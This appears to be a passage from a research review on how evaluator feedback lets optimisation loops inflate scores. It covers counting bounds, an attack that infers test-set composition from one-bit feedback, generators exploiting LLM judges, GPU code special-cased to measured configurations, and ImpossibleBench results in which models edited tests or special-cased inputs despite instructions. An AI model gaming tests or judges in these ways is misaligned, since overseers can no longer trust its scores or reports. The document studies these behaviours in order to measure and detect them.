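If a program was written before the evaluator drew its test cases at random, the program's average score on those cases is probably close to its true average over all possible cases. For *m* cases, each scored between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability that the two averages differ by more than *ε* is at most 2*e*^(−2*mε*²). This guarantee doesn't cover a program that the generator wrote after receiving feedback on the cases, because that program may fit their peculiarities.

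Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to restore a guarantee by counting. Suppose the feedback over a whole run can take only |*F*| different forms. With the generator's random choices fixed, each form leads to one final program, so there are at most |*F*| possible final programs. Anyone could in principle list them all before the evaluator draws its cases, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one. The chance that at least one of them has a large gap is therefore at most |*F*| times the bound for a single program.

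Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give the result in this form. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is now a chosen failure probability,

gap ≤ √( (ln |*F*| + ln(2/*δ*)) / (2*m*) )

The capacity of the feedback is the logarithm of the number of possible messages. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly and can overfit to the data behind the leaderboard. Its method updates a team's best score only when a new submission beats it, and rounds the score it releases. Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version that returns only whether the submission improved on the best so far. This can reveal less than one bit per attempt. For example, if seven of 50 attempts are improvements,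 including the first, there are about 14 million possible patterns of improvement. Specifying one of them takes 16 nats, compared with 35 nats for 50 unrestricted bits.

Dwork and colleagues also show that an evaluator can safely give longer answers if it adds enough random noise that no single case has much influence on them. This is the idea behind differential privacy.

### Twenty rounds on a hundred cases

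Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, apply the counting argument to a loop in which one language model improves another's prompts, tools and workflow. The optimiser can read the training runs in full. For a separate set of validation tasks, it receives only a summary with the accuracy in each round, the identifiers of up to 30 tasks whose outcome changed, and some information on errors. This summary influences later edits, so accuracy on the validation tasks can overstate accuracy on new ones. They prove that the expected overstatement is at most

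√( (ln |*F*| + ln(*T* + 1)) / (2*m*) )

where *T* is the number of rounds and *m* the number of validation tasks. The term ln(*T* + 1) accounts for choosing among the starting version and the *T* later ones at the end.

Here is the formula for 20 rounds on 100 cases:

| Feedback in each round | Possible messages per round | ln \|*F*\| over 20 rounds | Bound on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved or not | 2 | 14 nats | 0.29 |
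| Number of cases passed | 101 | 92 nats | 0.69 |
| Whether each case was fixed, broken or unchanged | 3^100 | 2,197 nats | 3.32 |

If measured accuracy averages 80%, a bound of 0.29 means that true accuracy could average as low as 51%. A bound of 3.32 rules out no value of true accuracy, because accuracy lies between 0 and 1.

More test cases lower the bound in the first two rows. To reach 0.05, the loop with one bit per round needs about 3,400 cases and the loop with scores needs about 43,000. In the third row, no number of cases is enough, because the list grows with the test set and *m* cancels out of the main term. The bound stays near √(*T* × ln 3 / 2), which is 0.74 for one round and 3.3 for 20.

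The loop in *VERSE* had six rounds and 50 validation tasks. The formula gives 0.51 for accuracy figures alone, but the summaries contain more than accuracy figures. Wang and colleagues note that the bounds are informative only when ln |*F*| is small relative to the number of tasks.

A written critique of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a capacity of about 1,150 nats, or 250 times that of a score from 0 to 100. This figure greatly overstates what a critique reveals about the test cases, because most sequences of tokens aren't sensible English and much of a typical critique describes the generator's own attempt. Another version of the bound in *VERSE* uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable the feedback is, and would give a lower figure for critiques that mostly repeat stock phrases.

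The judge with 64 features shows a more basic limit. A message that names one of the features contains ln 64 = 4.2 nats, slightly less than the 4.6 nats in a score from 0 to 100, yet it completely reveals the blind spot. The bound still holds because it compares the same judge's scores on the test cases and on new cases. Those scores agree well if the judge rewards closing quotations everywhere.

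Limiting the length of feedback protects test cases better than it protects a decision rule. A short message can reveal only a little of the information in a hundred test cases and their answers, but one sentence may be enough to reveal a judge's bad habit.

### Inflation from one bit per round

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves a similar ceiling and then shows that a generator can come close to it. Suppose the loop returns *k* bits in total about *N* test cases, and payoffs have a range of *B*. With probability at least 1 − *β*, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

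*r* = *B* × √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)) / (2*N*) )

For 20 one-bit rounds on 100 cases at 95% confidence, the ceiling is 0.30 of the range, nearly the same as the figure from *VERSE*. It applies to every generator, whatever its strategy.

The ceiling is useless for small test sets. With ten rounds and three test configurations, *r* is 1.33 times the range at one bit per round. With six measurements per round, at 64 bits for each of the three configurations, it is 14.9 times the range. Certifying the same run to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations with one bit per round and about 67,000 with the six measurements.

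Suppose the test cases belong to *m* equally common types, and the generator can write programs that recognise a case's type and do better or worse on it by *σ*. The attack then proceeds as follows.

1. Pair up the types, for example geometry with algebra.
2. For each pair, submit a program that does better on geometry and worse on algebra, and ask whether it beats a neutral program. The one-bit answer shows which type is more common in the test set.
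3. Write a final program that does better on the more common type in each pair and worse on the other.

The final program scores higher than the neutral one on the test set, even though the two are equally good over all possible cases, where the gains and losses cancel. If a test set of 48 questions includes six on geometry and three on algebra, and *σ* is half the scoring range, this pair of topics alone adds 0.5 × (6 − 3)/48, or about 3 points on a scale of 100.

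Gallego proves that the expected inflation over all pairs is at least (*σ*/8) × √(*m*/*N*), provided there are at least four times as many cases as types. With 12 types, 48 cases and six bits, the guaranteed average inflation is about 3 points, and simulations gave about 14. The attack uses *k* = *m*/2 bits, so the inflation grows in proportion to √(*k*/*N*), as the ceiling does. Withholding explanations therefore doesn't make a loop safe in general. The result depends on the generator being able to write programs that treat types of case differently, which frontier models did unprompted in Gallego's experiments with GPU code.

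Gallego also analyses programs that name individual cases, as the hard-coded median function does. If no possible case has a probability above *μ* and a program names at most *L* of them, the expected inflation of its score on *N* test cases is at most 2*σL* × √(*μ*/*N*). For a program that names 128 of 100,000 equally likely values and is tested on 2,048 cases, the expected inflation is at most 0.018*σ*.

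The proof treats the named cases as a fixed list, so it covers guesses but not names copied from feedback. It doesn't cover the hard-coded median function, because that function's two lists came from the trace. Having many possible cases also doesn't protect against programs that treat broad groups differently, such as small and large problems, since each group is common enough to matter.

### What an uninformative bound leaves open

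A bound above 1 allows for gaming but doesn't show that any happens. The counting argument covers the worst case, where the generator might use every bit of feedback to fit quirks of the test set, but real generators may use few bits that way. In *VERSE*, the optimiser learns which validation tasks changed but never sees their content, so it has little information for building special cases. The formula counts the list of changes in full, just as it would if the optimiser could see the tasks.

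In practice, machine-learning benchmarks have suffered less from overfitting than the worst case suggests. Bertran and colleagues cite a project that built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Models were less accurate on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely transferred. Another study compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

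Bertran and colleagues also had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, giving them a numerical validation score after each of up to several hundred attempts. Validation and held-out results stayed close on all eight. The formula from *VERSE* would have allowed an inflation of 0.51 for 300 scored attempts on 5,000 examples.

The same agents overfitted when the researchers let them read the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The experiment changed access and instructions together, and some tasks had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, so it doesn't show how much of the overfitting came from access alone. The ordinary runs had at least 5,000 validation examples for most datasets, far more than the few dozen cases in many feedback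 loops, where chance quirks of the sample matter more.

This reassuring evidence concerns test cases, and it comes mostly from tasks where a program compares a prediction with a fixed answer. Such a program has no preferences about style or tone for a generator to discover, but a language model that judges essays does. The same preferences would affect the model's scores on new essays, so measuring how much a generator exploits them requires an independent evaluator.

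## Exploiting a language-model judge

A judge's scores can rise because the drafts improve or because the generator adapts to the judge's scoring without improving them. In 2024, Pan and colleagues used human graders to distinguish these causes.

### Essays graded by a model and by people

The experiment began with 23 college application essays written by people. One model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge for five rounds of revision. In each round the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and wrote comments and suggestions. The author received all of this and rewrote the essay. Afterwards, 23 paid graders with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. Three graders scored each essay, and no grader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

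With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds, so the two diverged less.

In a control condition, another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The final essays therefore received inflated scores only when the judge had the conversation in its prompt, which complicates the idea that the author had found weaknesses in the judge.

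Pan and colleagues varied whether the author and the judge could each see one or three past rounds. The judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one role saw more history than in the condition with one round each. This pattern doesn't fit the obvious explanation that a judge goes easy on a draft that follows its own advice. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 essays per condition, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap when the numbers differed.

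The study shows that a loop with critiques can inflate a judge's scores. It doesn't show whether the critiques made the inflation worse, because the author always received scores and critiques together.

### Papers revised for an AI reviewer

Several newer studies run a similar loop on scientific papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), papers that AI reviewers had rejected gained 0.30 to 0.36 points on average after being revised based on the reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "paper laundering" for automated revision that changes only the wording of a paper to suit an AI reviewer.

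In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tested this on 984 papers submitted to language-processing conferences. For ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from 2026, reviewed each paper and edited it in response. The researchers also rescored the papers without editing them, because a model's score for the same paper varies between runs.

| Edits allowed | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
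|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Anything, including invented results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic editing, but they also rose for 27% of the unedited papers, so the editing itself helped much less than the 36% suggests. The effect was larger for papers the conference had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell. Allowing the model to invent results did not raise scores further. It mostly added detail about methods instead, and Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training kept it from inventing results or that the additions made the papers inconsistent.

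They couldn't tell how much of the gain was gaming, because clearer writing is a real improvement and no human regraded the edited papers.

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, found signs of real improvement in papers revised by a system that could change code and run new experiments as well as edit text. The system revised 30 conference papers, 25 of them rejected, over five rounds. Papers improved much more when it received a fresh AI review each round than when it received a fixed instruction to review its own work. A second AI reviewer, whose reviews the system never received, also scored the later versions higher. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea, roughly as one would expect from genuine revision. Still, the two AI reviewers may have similar preferences, and this study had no human graders for the revised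 papers either.

In both *Review Arcade* and *AppliedScientist*, the reviewer scored each version without seeing the earlier ones. The inflation in the essay study seemed to come from shared history, which these two setups lack, so they can't show whether newer models would repeat it. Neither paper includes a condition in which the author receives only a score.

### Critiques from a judge that lacks the requirements

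Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, did include a score-only condition, and they measured the result with a program rather than a judge. They used IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A model answered, received a report on its answer, and revised it once. The table shows how much the share of requirements met changed for 300 answers.

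| Report to the model | Change |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | +0.036 |
| Written comments | +0.059 |
| Judge's list of requirements that failed | +0.013 |
| Checking program's list of requirements that failed | +0.074 |
| None, only an instruction to revise | +0.059 |

Written comments did no worse than a score and no better than an instruction to revise. The difference between comments and score was about ten of roughly 460 requirements, and Kumar and colleagues give no margin of error for it. The score also gave little information, because about two thirds of the answers got a 5.

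This comparison only partly tests the worry about explanations, because the study doesn't report how the judge would have scored the revised answers. It shows what happened to real quality but not whether the judge's scores became inflated. One round also gives a generator little chance to learn what the judge tends to reward.

Another of their experiments shows that critiques can do harm even without gaming. The judge saw only the answer, not the instruction. Over three rounds of revision, the share of requirements met fell from 0.851 to 0.731, then 0.706, then 0.683. In a single round on the full set of 1,080 answers, revision met 90 requirements that had been missed and broke 331 that had been met. In 185 of those 331 cases, the judge had criticized something that was already right. The other 146 were side effects of edits made for other reasons.

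With a judge this badly informed, the loss in one round shrank from 0.101 to 0.038 when the model acted on only the most severe complaint. Most deployed judges see the user's request but may not see a separate list of house rules. Kumar and colleagues simulated this by hiding only the requirements on format, length, wording and structure from the judge, and the share still fell by 0.080.

### An optimiser that copied the judge's vocabulary

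A generator can also satisfy the judge at the expense of the task even when the judge has all the information it needs. The clearest case is the production system described earlier, from Wahi (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. An agent checked contract clauses for violations and explained each finding, and a judge compared the explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The prompt optimiser changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The agent then satisfied the judge far more often but identified defects no more precisely.

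Two models produced the change. The first, called the Critic, read the failed cases with their verdicts and wrote a diagnosis. The second drafted new instructions from the diagnosis and never saw the evaluation. Wahi doesn't specify whether the verdicts included the judge's reasons, but writes that nothing in the history of edits had pointed to the judge's sensitivity to keywords. If the failed cases came with the human explanations, the Critic could have noticed the missing terms without help from the judge. There was no score-only version of the loop for comparison, so we can't tell from this case what explanations contributed.

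The size of the effect, a rise in the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, is also uncertain. The test suites that scored explanations this way had at most 19 cases each. Unless the rates combine several suites, 23.1% can only mean 3 out of 13, and no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two rates must come from different numbers of cases. Some of the extra passes may have been deserved. Wahi describes another case in which this kind of judge failed a sound explanation for lacking a standard phrase.

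The same report describes a loop in which the judge definitely gave reasons for its decisions. Another model, the Teacher, reviewed each change to the agent's instructions before it took effect. If the Teacher rejected a change, the optimiser read its objections and could try again, up to three times. Wahi concedes that a change accepted on the third attempt might be better, or might only be better at persuading the Teacher. In about fifty rounds, the Teacher approved six changes that then lowered the measured pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi does not record how many of the six followed earlier rejections, which would help to show whether the explanations taught the optimiser to persuade the Teacher.

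*Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) traces the copying of a judge's criteria to detailed feedback. GEPA, the prompt optimiser that learns from written descriptions of failures, was improving a GPT-6 model's instructions for financial analysis. The feedback listed failures separately for each scoring dimension, and GEPA copied the judge's rules on templates and field names from this feedback into the new prompt. When the researchers deleted the copied rules, the score on held-out cases fell. They call this drop the judge-gaming component.

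That label is doubtful. After the deletion, the format score was still a perfect 1.0, so the drop seems to have come from accuracy. The block may have helped the model answer correctly, or the accuracy measure may depend on field names. If the user needs those field names, following the rules is also part of the task.

### Removing the explanations from GEPA

The study that comes closest to testing this worry directly also uses GEPA. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) optimised two prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. One prompt was for the component that plans and writes, and the other was for the component that searches. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 rewrote its prompts.

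The reward for a report is

*R* = *A* × (0.25 × links + 0.30 × relevance + 0.30 × support + 0.15 × numbering)

where *A* is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 if not. The other terms measure whether each cited page exists in the collection, whether it is about the claim, whether it supports the claim, and whether the citations have correct numbers. Small OpenAI models judge relevance and support, and ordinary code checks links and numbering. A mixture of code and a model decides *A*.

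GEPA used 24 training tasks and chose the best prompts by their reward on 24 validation tasks. On a held-out test of 500 tasks on other topics, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, and it rose by 0.130 and 0.112 in two repeat runs.

For the ablation, Lumer and colleagues changed what the evaluator sent back. The full version listed each part of the reward and included the judges' reasons for the weakest citations. The scalar version gave one number. Two other versions kept the detailed feedback, but one limited the reward to three levels and the other averaged three scorings. The researchers ran each version twice and used the full version's evaluator to score all the final prompts on the same 120 held-out tasks.

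| Evaluator during optimisation | Validation gain | Transfer | Gap | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | +0.118 | +0.075 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Full feedback, three-level reward | +0.150 | +0.079 | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| Full feedback, scored three times | +0.109 | +0.059 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Single number | +0.040 | −0.021 | 0.061 | 0.030 |

The gap, the part of the validation gain that did not transfer, was 0.043 with full feedback and 0.061 with a single number. If explanations mainly helped the optimiser exploit its evaluator, the gap should have been larger with full feedback. Lumer and colleagues conclude that poor feedback leads to more gaming and that detailed feedback makes the gains transfer.

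### How far the result can be trusted

The two gaps differ by 0.018, which is less than the spread between runs in either condition. The three runs of the main experiment, which all used full feedback, better indicate how much the gap varies by chance. Their gaps were 0.123, 0.160 and 0.034.

The scalar condition also provides less evidence than two runs would suggest, because GEPA accepted no changes in one of them. If that run counts as zero gain on both measures, the averages imply that the other run gained 0.080 on validation and lost 0.042 on the held-out tasks. The reported spread of 0.030 fits this exactly if it is a standard deviation. The gap of 0.061 would then be the average of a zero gap in one run and a gap of 0.122 in the other.

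Even the loss of 0.042 could be chance. The effect size in the main experiment implies that the change in reward on a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The standard error for 120 tasks is therefore about 0.03, and the loss is only 1.4 times that. A safer conclusion is that the scalar runs produced no transfer, rather than negative transfer. The 0.096 advantage of full feedback in transfer is more convincing, though two runs per condition are too few to establish its size.

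Validation reward also rose more with full feedback (by 0.118) than with a single number (by 0.040). The gaps therefore come from optimisers that were not equally successful, and an optimiser that barely raises the score has had little opportunity to exploit anything.

Moreover, the scalar version removed both the separate scores for each part of the reward and the judges' written reasons, so the written reasons may explain only part of the difference. In Lin and colleagues' document-ranking experiments, separate measurements helped on their own.

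The most serious limitation in studying exploitation here is that the same kind of evaluator scored the held-out tasks. If the model learned to exploit a flaw in the evaluator that was present in both training and testing, the resulting gains would be counted as transfer.

One rule that GEPA produced shows how this could happen. Under the rule, the agent had to split sentences with several claims so that each claim had its own citation. Suppose a sentence makes two claims and its source supports only one. With a single citation, the sentence would probably score 0 for support. If the agent splits it, the two citations score 1 and 0, an average of 0.5, although the report still contains the same unsupported claim. Readers may well prefer the split version because they can see which claim has a source, but part of the higher score comes from the way the reward counts citations. The reward also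 has no term for completeness, so an agent could raise it by leaving out claims that are hard to support.

In one of two checks on the judges, a member of Lumer's team labelled 48 pairs of claims and sources by hand, without knowing the judges' decisions. The judge for factual support agreed with those labels 80% of the time. In seven of its nine errors it was too lenient, typically accepting a source that was on the right subject but didn't support the exact claim. An optimiser could exploit a consistent error like this.

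They also had a judge from another company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, rescore reports from the original and the optimised prompts on 12 held-out tasks. The gain was 0.129 with this judge and 0.069 with the OpenAI judges on the same tasks. That is mildly reassuring, but with 12 tasks the standard error is about 0.09. The check covers only the main experiment, so it doesn't show whether full feedback led to more exploitation than a single number did. The new judge also applied the same reward, with the same omissions.

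*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies judges that score an answer without a reference solution, while another model learns through self-play to produce answers they accept. The judge accepted wrong answers at a rate of 0.719. The rate fell to 0.012 when the judge had to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's. A second judge used as a check may therefore accept the same plausible errors if it also reads the candidate's answer without first committing to its own.

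### Memorised answers that earned nothing

GEPA also used the cruder kind of exploitation, copying answers into its prompts. The best prompts in the main run had sections containing training questions, their answers and the addresses of the sources, which made up 52% of the words in the planning prompt and 39% in the search prompt. The copied material included the number of languages that a certain model supports and the date of a central bank's policy.

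This answer key is unlikely to explain why the validation gain (0.202) was larger than the held-out gain (0.079). The validation tasks covered different topics from the training tasks, so a key to the training questions could hardly have helped. Lumer and colleagues also tested the prompts on the 24 training questions, where the key should have helped most. The gain was 0.090, close to the held-out result. On 96 new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics in the answer key and 0.154 for the others.

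They attribute the missing validation gain to luck instead. GEPA picked the best of seven candidates using a noisy judge's scores on 24 tasks, and a candidate picked this way tends to have scored above its true level.

The finding that the key did not increase the reward is plausible, but the numbers alone don't prove it. With 24 questions, the standard error is about 0.065, so the gain of 0.090 is compatible with either no benefit from the key or a considerable one. A better reason to believe the finding is that the key had almost nothing to add. The original and optimised prompts both got 92% of the training questions right, and once an answer is right, the reward depends entirely on citations. Several entries in the key were also wrong.

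Memorised answers could help in a task where the agent rarely finds the answer itself. Lumer and colleagues expect more pressure to memorise in narrow fields where the same names and facts recur. Their result therefore shows that an optimiser will copy answers even when it gains nothing from them, but it doesn't show that copying is harmless.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Each of these studies has some of the parts that a direct test needs, but none has all of them.

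| Study | Compares a score with an explanation | Reports the judge's scores after revision | Grades from outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | No | Yes | People |
| Hatzel and colleagues | No | Yes | None |
| Vats and colleagues | No | Yes | A second AI reviewer |
| Kumar and colleagues | Yes | No | A program |
| Lumer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | A small check of the main run only |

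A decisive experiment would give the generator only the judge's score in one condition and both the score and the critique in the other. Everything else would stay the same, including the generator, the judge, the tasks, the number of attempts, and the rule for keeping the best attempt.

The judge should write its critique in both conditions, and the program should hide it in one, because writing a critique could change the scores. When Wahi made a judge of code quality write its reasons before its score, exact agreement with reference scores on 54 codebases rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. The judge should also see each attempt separately, since the essay study found that a shared history alone can inflate scores.

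Every saved attempt then needs three grades: the score the loop used, a fresh score from the same judge, and a grade from people who don't know the condition or the round. If the fresh score is lower than the original, the difference is due to luck in the selection. If the fresh score has risen more than the human grade since the first attempt, the generator has exploited the judge. The judge may be too generous from the start, so Wahi proposes subtracting the initial difference between the judge's score and the human grade. Some human graders should work without the judge's rubric so they can notice what it omits.

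The last requirement is to compare the conditions at an equal gain in the judge's score, not only after an equal number of rounds. Here is an invented example on a ten-point scale:

| Condition | Judge's gain | Human gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, round 10 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Score and critique, round 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Score and critique, round 10 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

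After ten rounds, exploitation is almost four times as high with the critique. When the judge's gain is 1.0 in both conditions, the human gain is also the same. The critique therefore raised the judge's score further in ten rounds, but did not change how much human gain came with a given judge gain. Stopping at round 4 would have avoided the extra exploitation. If the human gain at round 4 had been 0.3 instead of 0.7, the critique would have steered the generator towards the judge's blind spots, and stopping early would not have solved the problem.

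Some score-only runs may never reach the chosen gain. Excluding them would bias the comparison towards lucky runs, so the researchers would have to choose a gain that nearly all runs reach or give the slower condition more rounds.

A third condition could return a separate score for each criterion without comments. This would show whether exploitation depends on the written explanation or only on knowing which criterion lost points. The researchers could also create a known gap in the judge's criteria, for example by hiding one requirement from it, and count how often the generator starts to neglect that requirement in each condition.

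The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. In the main experiment by Lumer and colleagues, the gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.065. If the new experiment varies as much, it would need about 200 optimisation runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.018, or about 26 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

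## Exploiting tests that report itemised results

When the evaluator is a test suite, it misses errors on inputs it never runs and can misgrade cases whose expected answers are wrong. Its detailed feedback (error messages and a result for each case) can reveal the test cases, as the trace did in the median example.

Exploitation is easier to measure with these tests than with a language-model judge, because researchers can hold back some cases and run the finished program on them.

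### GPU programs tuned to the measured cases

Gallego, who proved limits on how far feedback can inflate a score, also ran loops of this kind with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The models rewrote programs for a graphics processor (GPU) to make them faster, and nobody asked them to game the measurements. Ten tasks came from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography.

Each program reads settings, such as the size of the problem, at runtime and has to work for different combinations of them, which Gallego calls configurations. A run lasted 10 to 15 rounds of four steps each.

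1. The model read the task description, the best program so far and the feedback on its last attempt, and wrote a new program.
2. The test program ran it on three configurations.
3. The model received a result for each configuration, showing whether the output was correct and how fast the program ran. It also received an overall score, which was zero if any output was wrong.
4. The new program replaced the best one if its overall score was higher.

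After the last round, Gallego ran the best program on a held-out configuration whose results had never entered the feedback. In 53 of 65 runs, the best program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. In 16 of these 53 runs (30%), the improvement failed to transfer, meaning the program gave wrong output or was less than 5% faster than the original on the held-out configuration. Two programs gave wrong output, ten were slower and four ran at about the same speed.

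If the 53 wins were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 20% to 44%. But they share tasks and models, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Four kinds of failure

Two of the 16 failures were harmless because memory speed already limited the original program on the held-out configuration, so there was no room for improvement. Gallego sorts the other 14 into three kinds. A fourth kind covers programs that passed the held-out test only because the task description had named the held-out configuration. The table gives speeds relative to the original program, which has a speed of 1.

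| Kind of failure | Cases | Example | Measured speed | Held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast for the measured settings, neglected for others | 9 | Opus, sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong on a path that no measured case runs | 2 | Gemini, lookup proof | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| Special code for a held-out case named in the description | 4 | Gemini, hash function | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| Method that suits only the measured data | 3 | Gemini, sorting into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 |

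The lookup program had to support two number systems, but the measured configurations used only one. Gemini's code for the other contained a wrong constant, and no feedback could reveal the error because that code never ran. GPT-5.5 wrote the constant correctly, and its program was 46 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations and 27 times as fast on the held-out one.

The bucket program assumed that data would spread evenly over the buckets. In the held-out data, one bucket received about 38% of the items, and nearly all of the gain disappeared.

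The third kind counts as successful transfer in the 30% figure. With those four cases added and the two harmless ones left out, the measured gain or the held-out result was misleading in 18 of 53 wins (34%).

Language models did the grading, and deciding who introduced the cause of a failure takes some judgement. A second model graded 21 cases without seeing the first model's grades and agreed on the kind in 15. The speeds and wrong outputs don't depend on these grades.

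Some of these failures are hard to find by reading the code. In a program for multiplying binary polynomials, Opus sped up a shared routine by giving it a small table. The measured configurations used the routine three times per thread, but the held-out one used it 15 times, which exhausted the processor's fastest memory and cut the speed to 0.34. The program contains no special case to spot. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, reports that a language-model judge detected unambiguous cases very well and that held-out tests added little, but this probably doesn't extend to failures like the one above.

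### The sumcheck program

Sumcheck is a procedure used in cryptographic proofs. The program in this task takes *d* tables of numbers. At each of *d* + 1 points, it multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the products. All three measured configurations had *d* = 2, while the held-out one had *d* = 3 and a different number system.

In the fourth round, Opus wrote a program with this structure:

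```
if (d == 2u) {
    // three multiplications, written out by hand
} else {
    // general loop for every other d
}
```

Opus described the first branch as a fast path for "the benchmark case". The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations, so the loop kept it. On the held-out configuration, the program took the second branch and ran at 0.90 times the original speed, though its output was still correct.

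This program counts as a failure because the task description asked for code that handles its settings generally. The description also forbade hard-coding such values, and the program obeyed that rule literally by reading *d* at run time and then branching on it. Programmers often write a fast path for the common case, and this program would suit someone who only needs *d* = 2.

A general improvement was possible, since GPT-5.5's program for the same task was 10.1 times as fast on the measured configurations and 4.28 times as fast on the held-out one.

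Gallego repeated the Opus run once. The new program had no branch for *d* = 2, but Opus had improved multiplication only in the measured number system. The program ran 5.3 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations and 0.89 times as fast on the held-out one. The two runs slowed the held-out configuration through different changes, which suggests that the slowdown came more from the choice of measured cases than from one unlucky idea.

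### Removing the held-out case from the description

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions named the held-out configuration by mistake. As an experiment, Gallego ran each of these tasks with each of the three models, once with the original description and once with the held-out configuration removed from it.

With the original descriptions, four of the nine final programs contained code specifically for the held-out configuration. All four special cases disappeared when the descriptions no longer named that configuration. One program then gained a branch for the held-out setting, a standard length that GPT-5.5 could have known from public documents, but the program handled the other lengths equally well. About as many programs passed the held-out test either way, seven of nine with the original descriptions and eight of nine with the revised ones.

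The experiment shows that models will write code for a test case if the task description mentions it. It is less clear that the disclosure inflated the held-out results. Gallego's main evidence is GPT-5.5's program for one task, a transform used in the Kyber encryption scheme, where the held-out configuration requires different arithmetic. These are the held-out speeds for that task:

| Model | Held-out case named | Held-out case removed |
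|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

GPT-5.5 did worse without the disclosure, as expected if it had relied on the disclosure. But the other two models did much better, and each model was run only once per condition. In the main experiment, which used the original description, Gemini's program for this task reached 3.96, compared with 0.54 here, so differences of this size can evidently arise by chance.

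In both conditions, the model received a result for every measured configuration. Only the description it read before its first attempt differed, so the experiment did not compare scores with itemised feedback. None of Gallego's experiments, including those in the appendices, gave a model only the overall score.

The itemised results could plausibly have contributed. In the sample feedback that Gallego prints, each result has a label such as "poseidon2_t3_B4K", where "t3" means a setting called *t* equals 3. GPT-5.5's program for that task had a fast path for *t* = 3 and failed to transfer. A model given only the overall score would not have seen the labels, but it might have learned or guessed the same values from the task description.

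Itemised results could also have helped prevent a bad change. One of Opus's programs, a simulation of magnetism, became faster on the smallest measured grid and about 4% slower on the two larger ones. The results included this slowdown, but the loop kept the program because it selected only on the overall score, which had risen.

### Test access and repeated attempts

A more direct way to study exploitation is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the task descriptions. One version changes a single expected answer. The other adds a second copy of a test with a different expected answer, so that no ordinary program can pass both. Any program that passes must violate the description, so the share of tasks passed is the cheating rate.

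The instructions told models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. On repairs to real software projects, GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of tasks with contradictory tests and 76% of tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer. On short programming problems whose tests contained one wrong answer, it cheated on only 2.9%. The methods included editing the tests, writing code that treated the tested inputs as special cases, and creating an object that compares as equal to anything.

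Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Part of the drop in cheating follows from the method itself, because a model that hasn't seen the wrong answer a test expects is unlikely to produce it by accident. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. This stopped the models from editing tests, but not from writing special cases to pass them.

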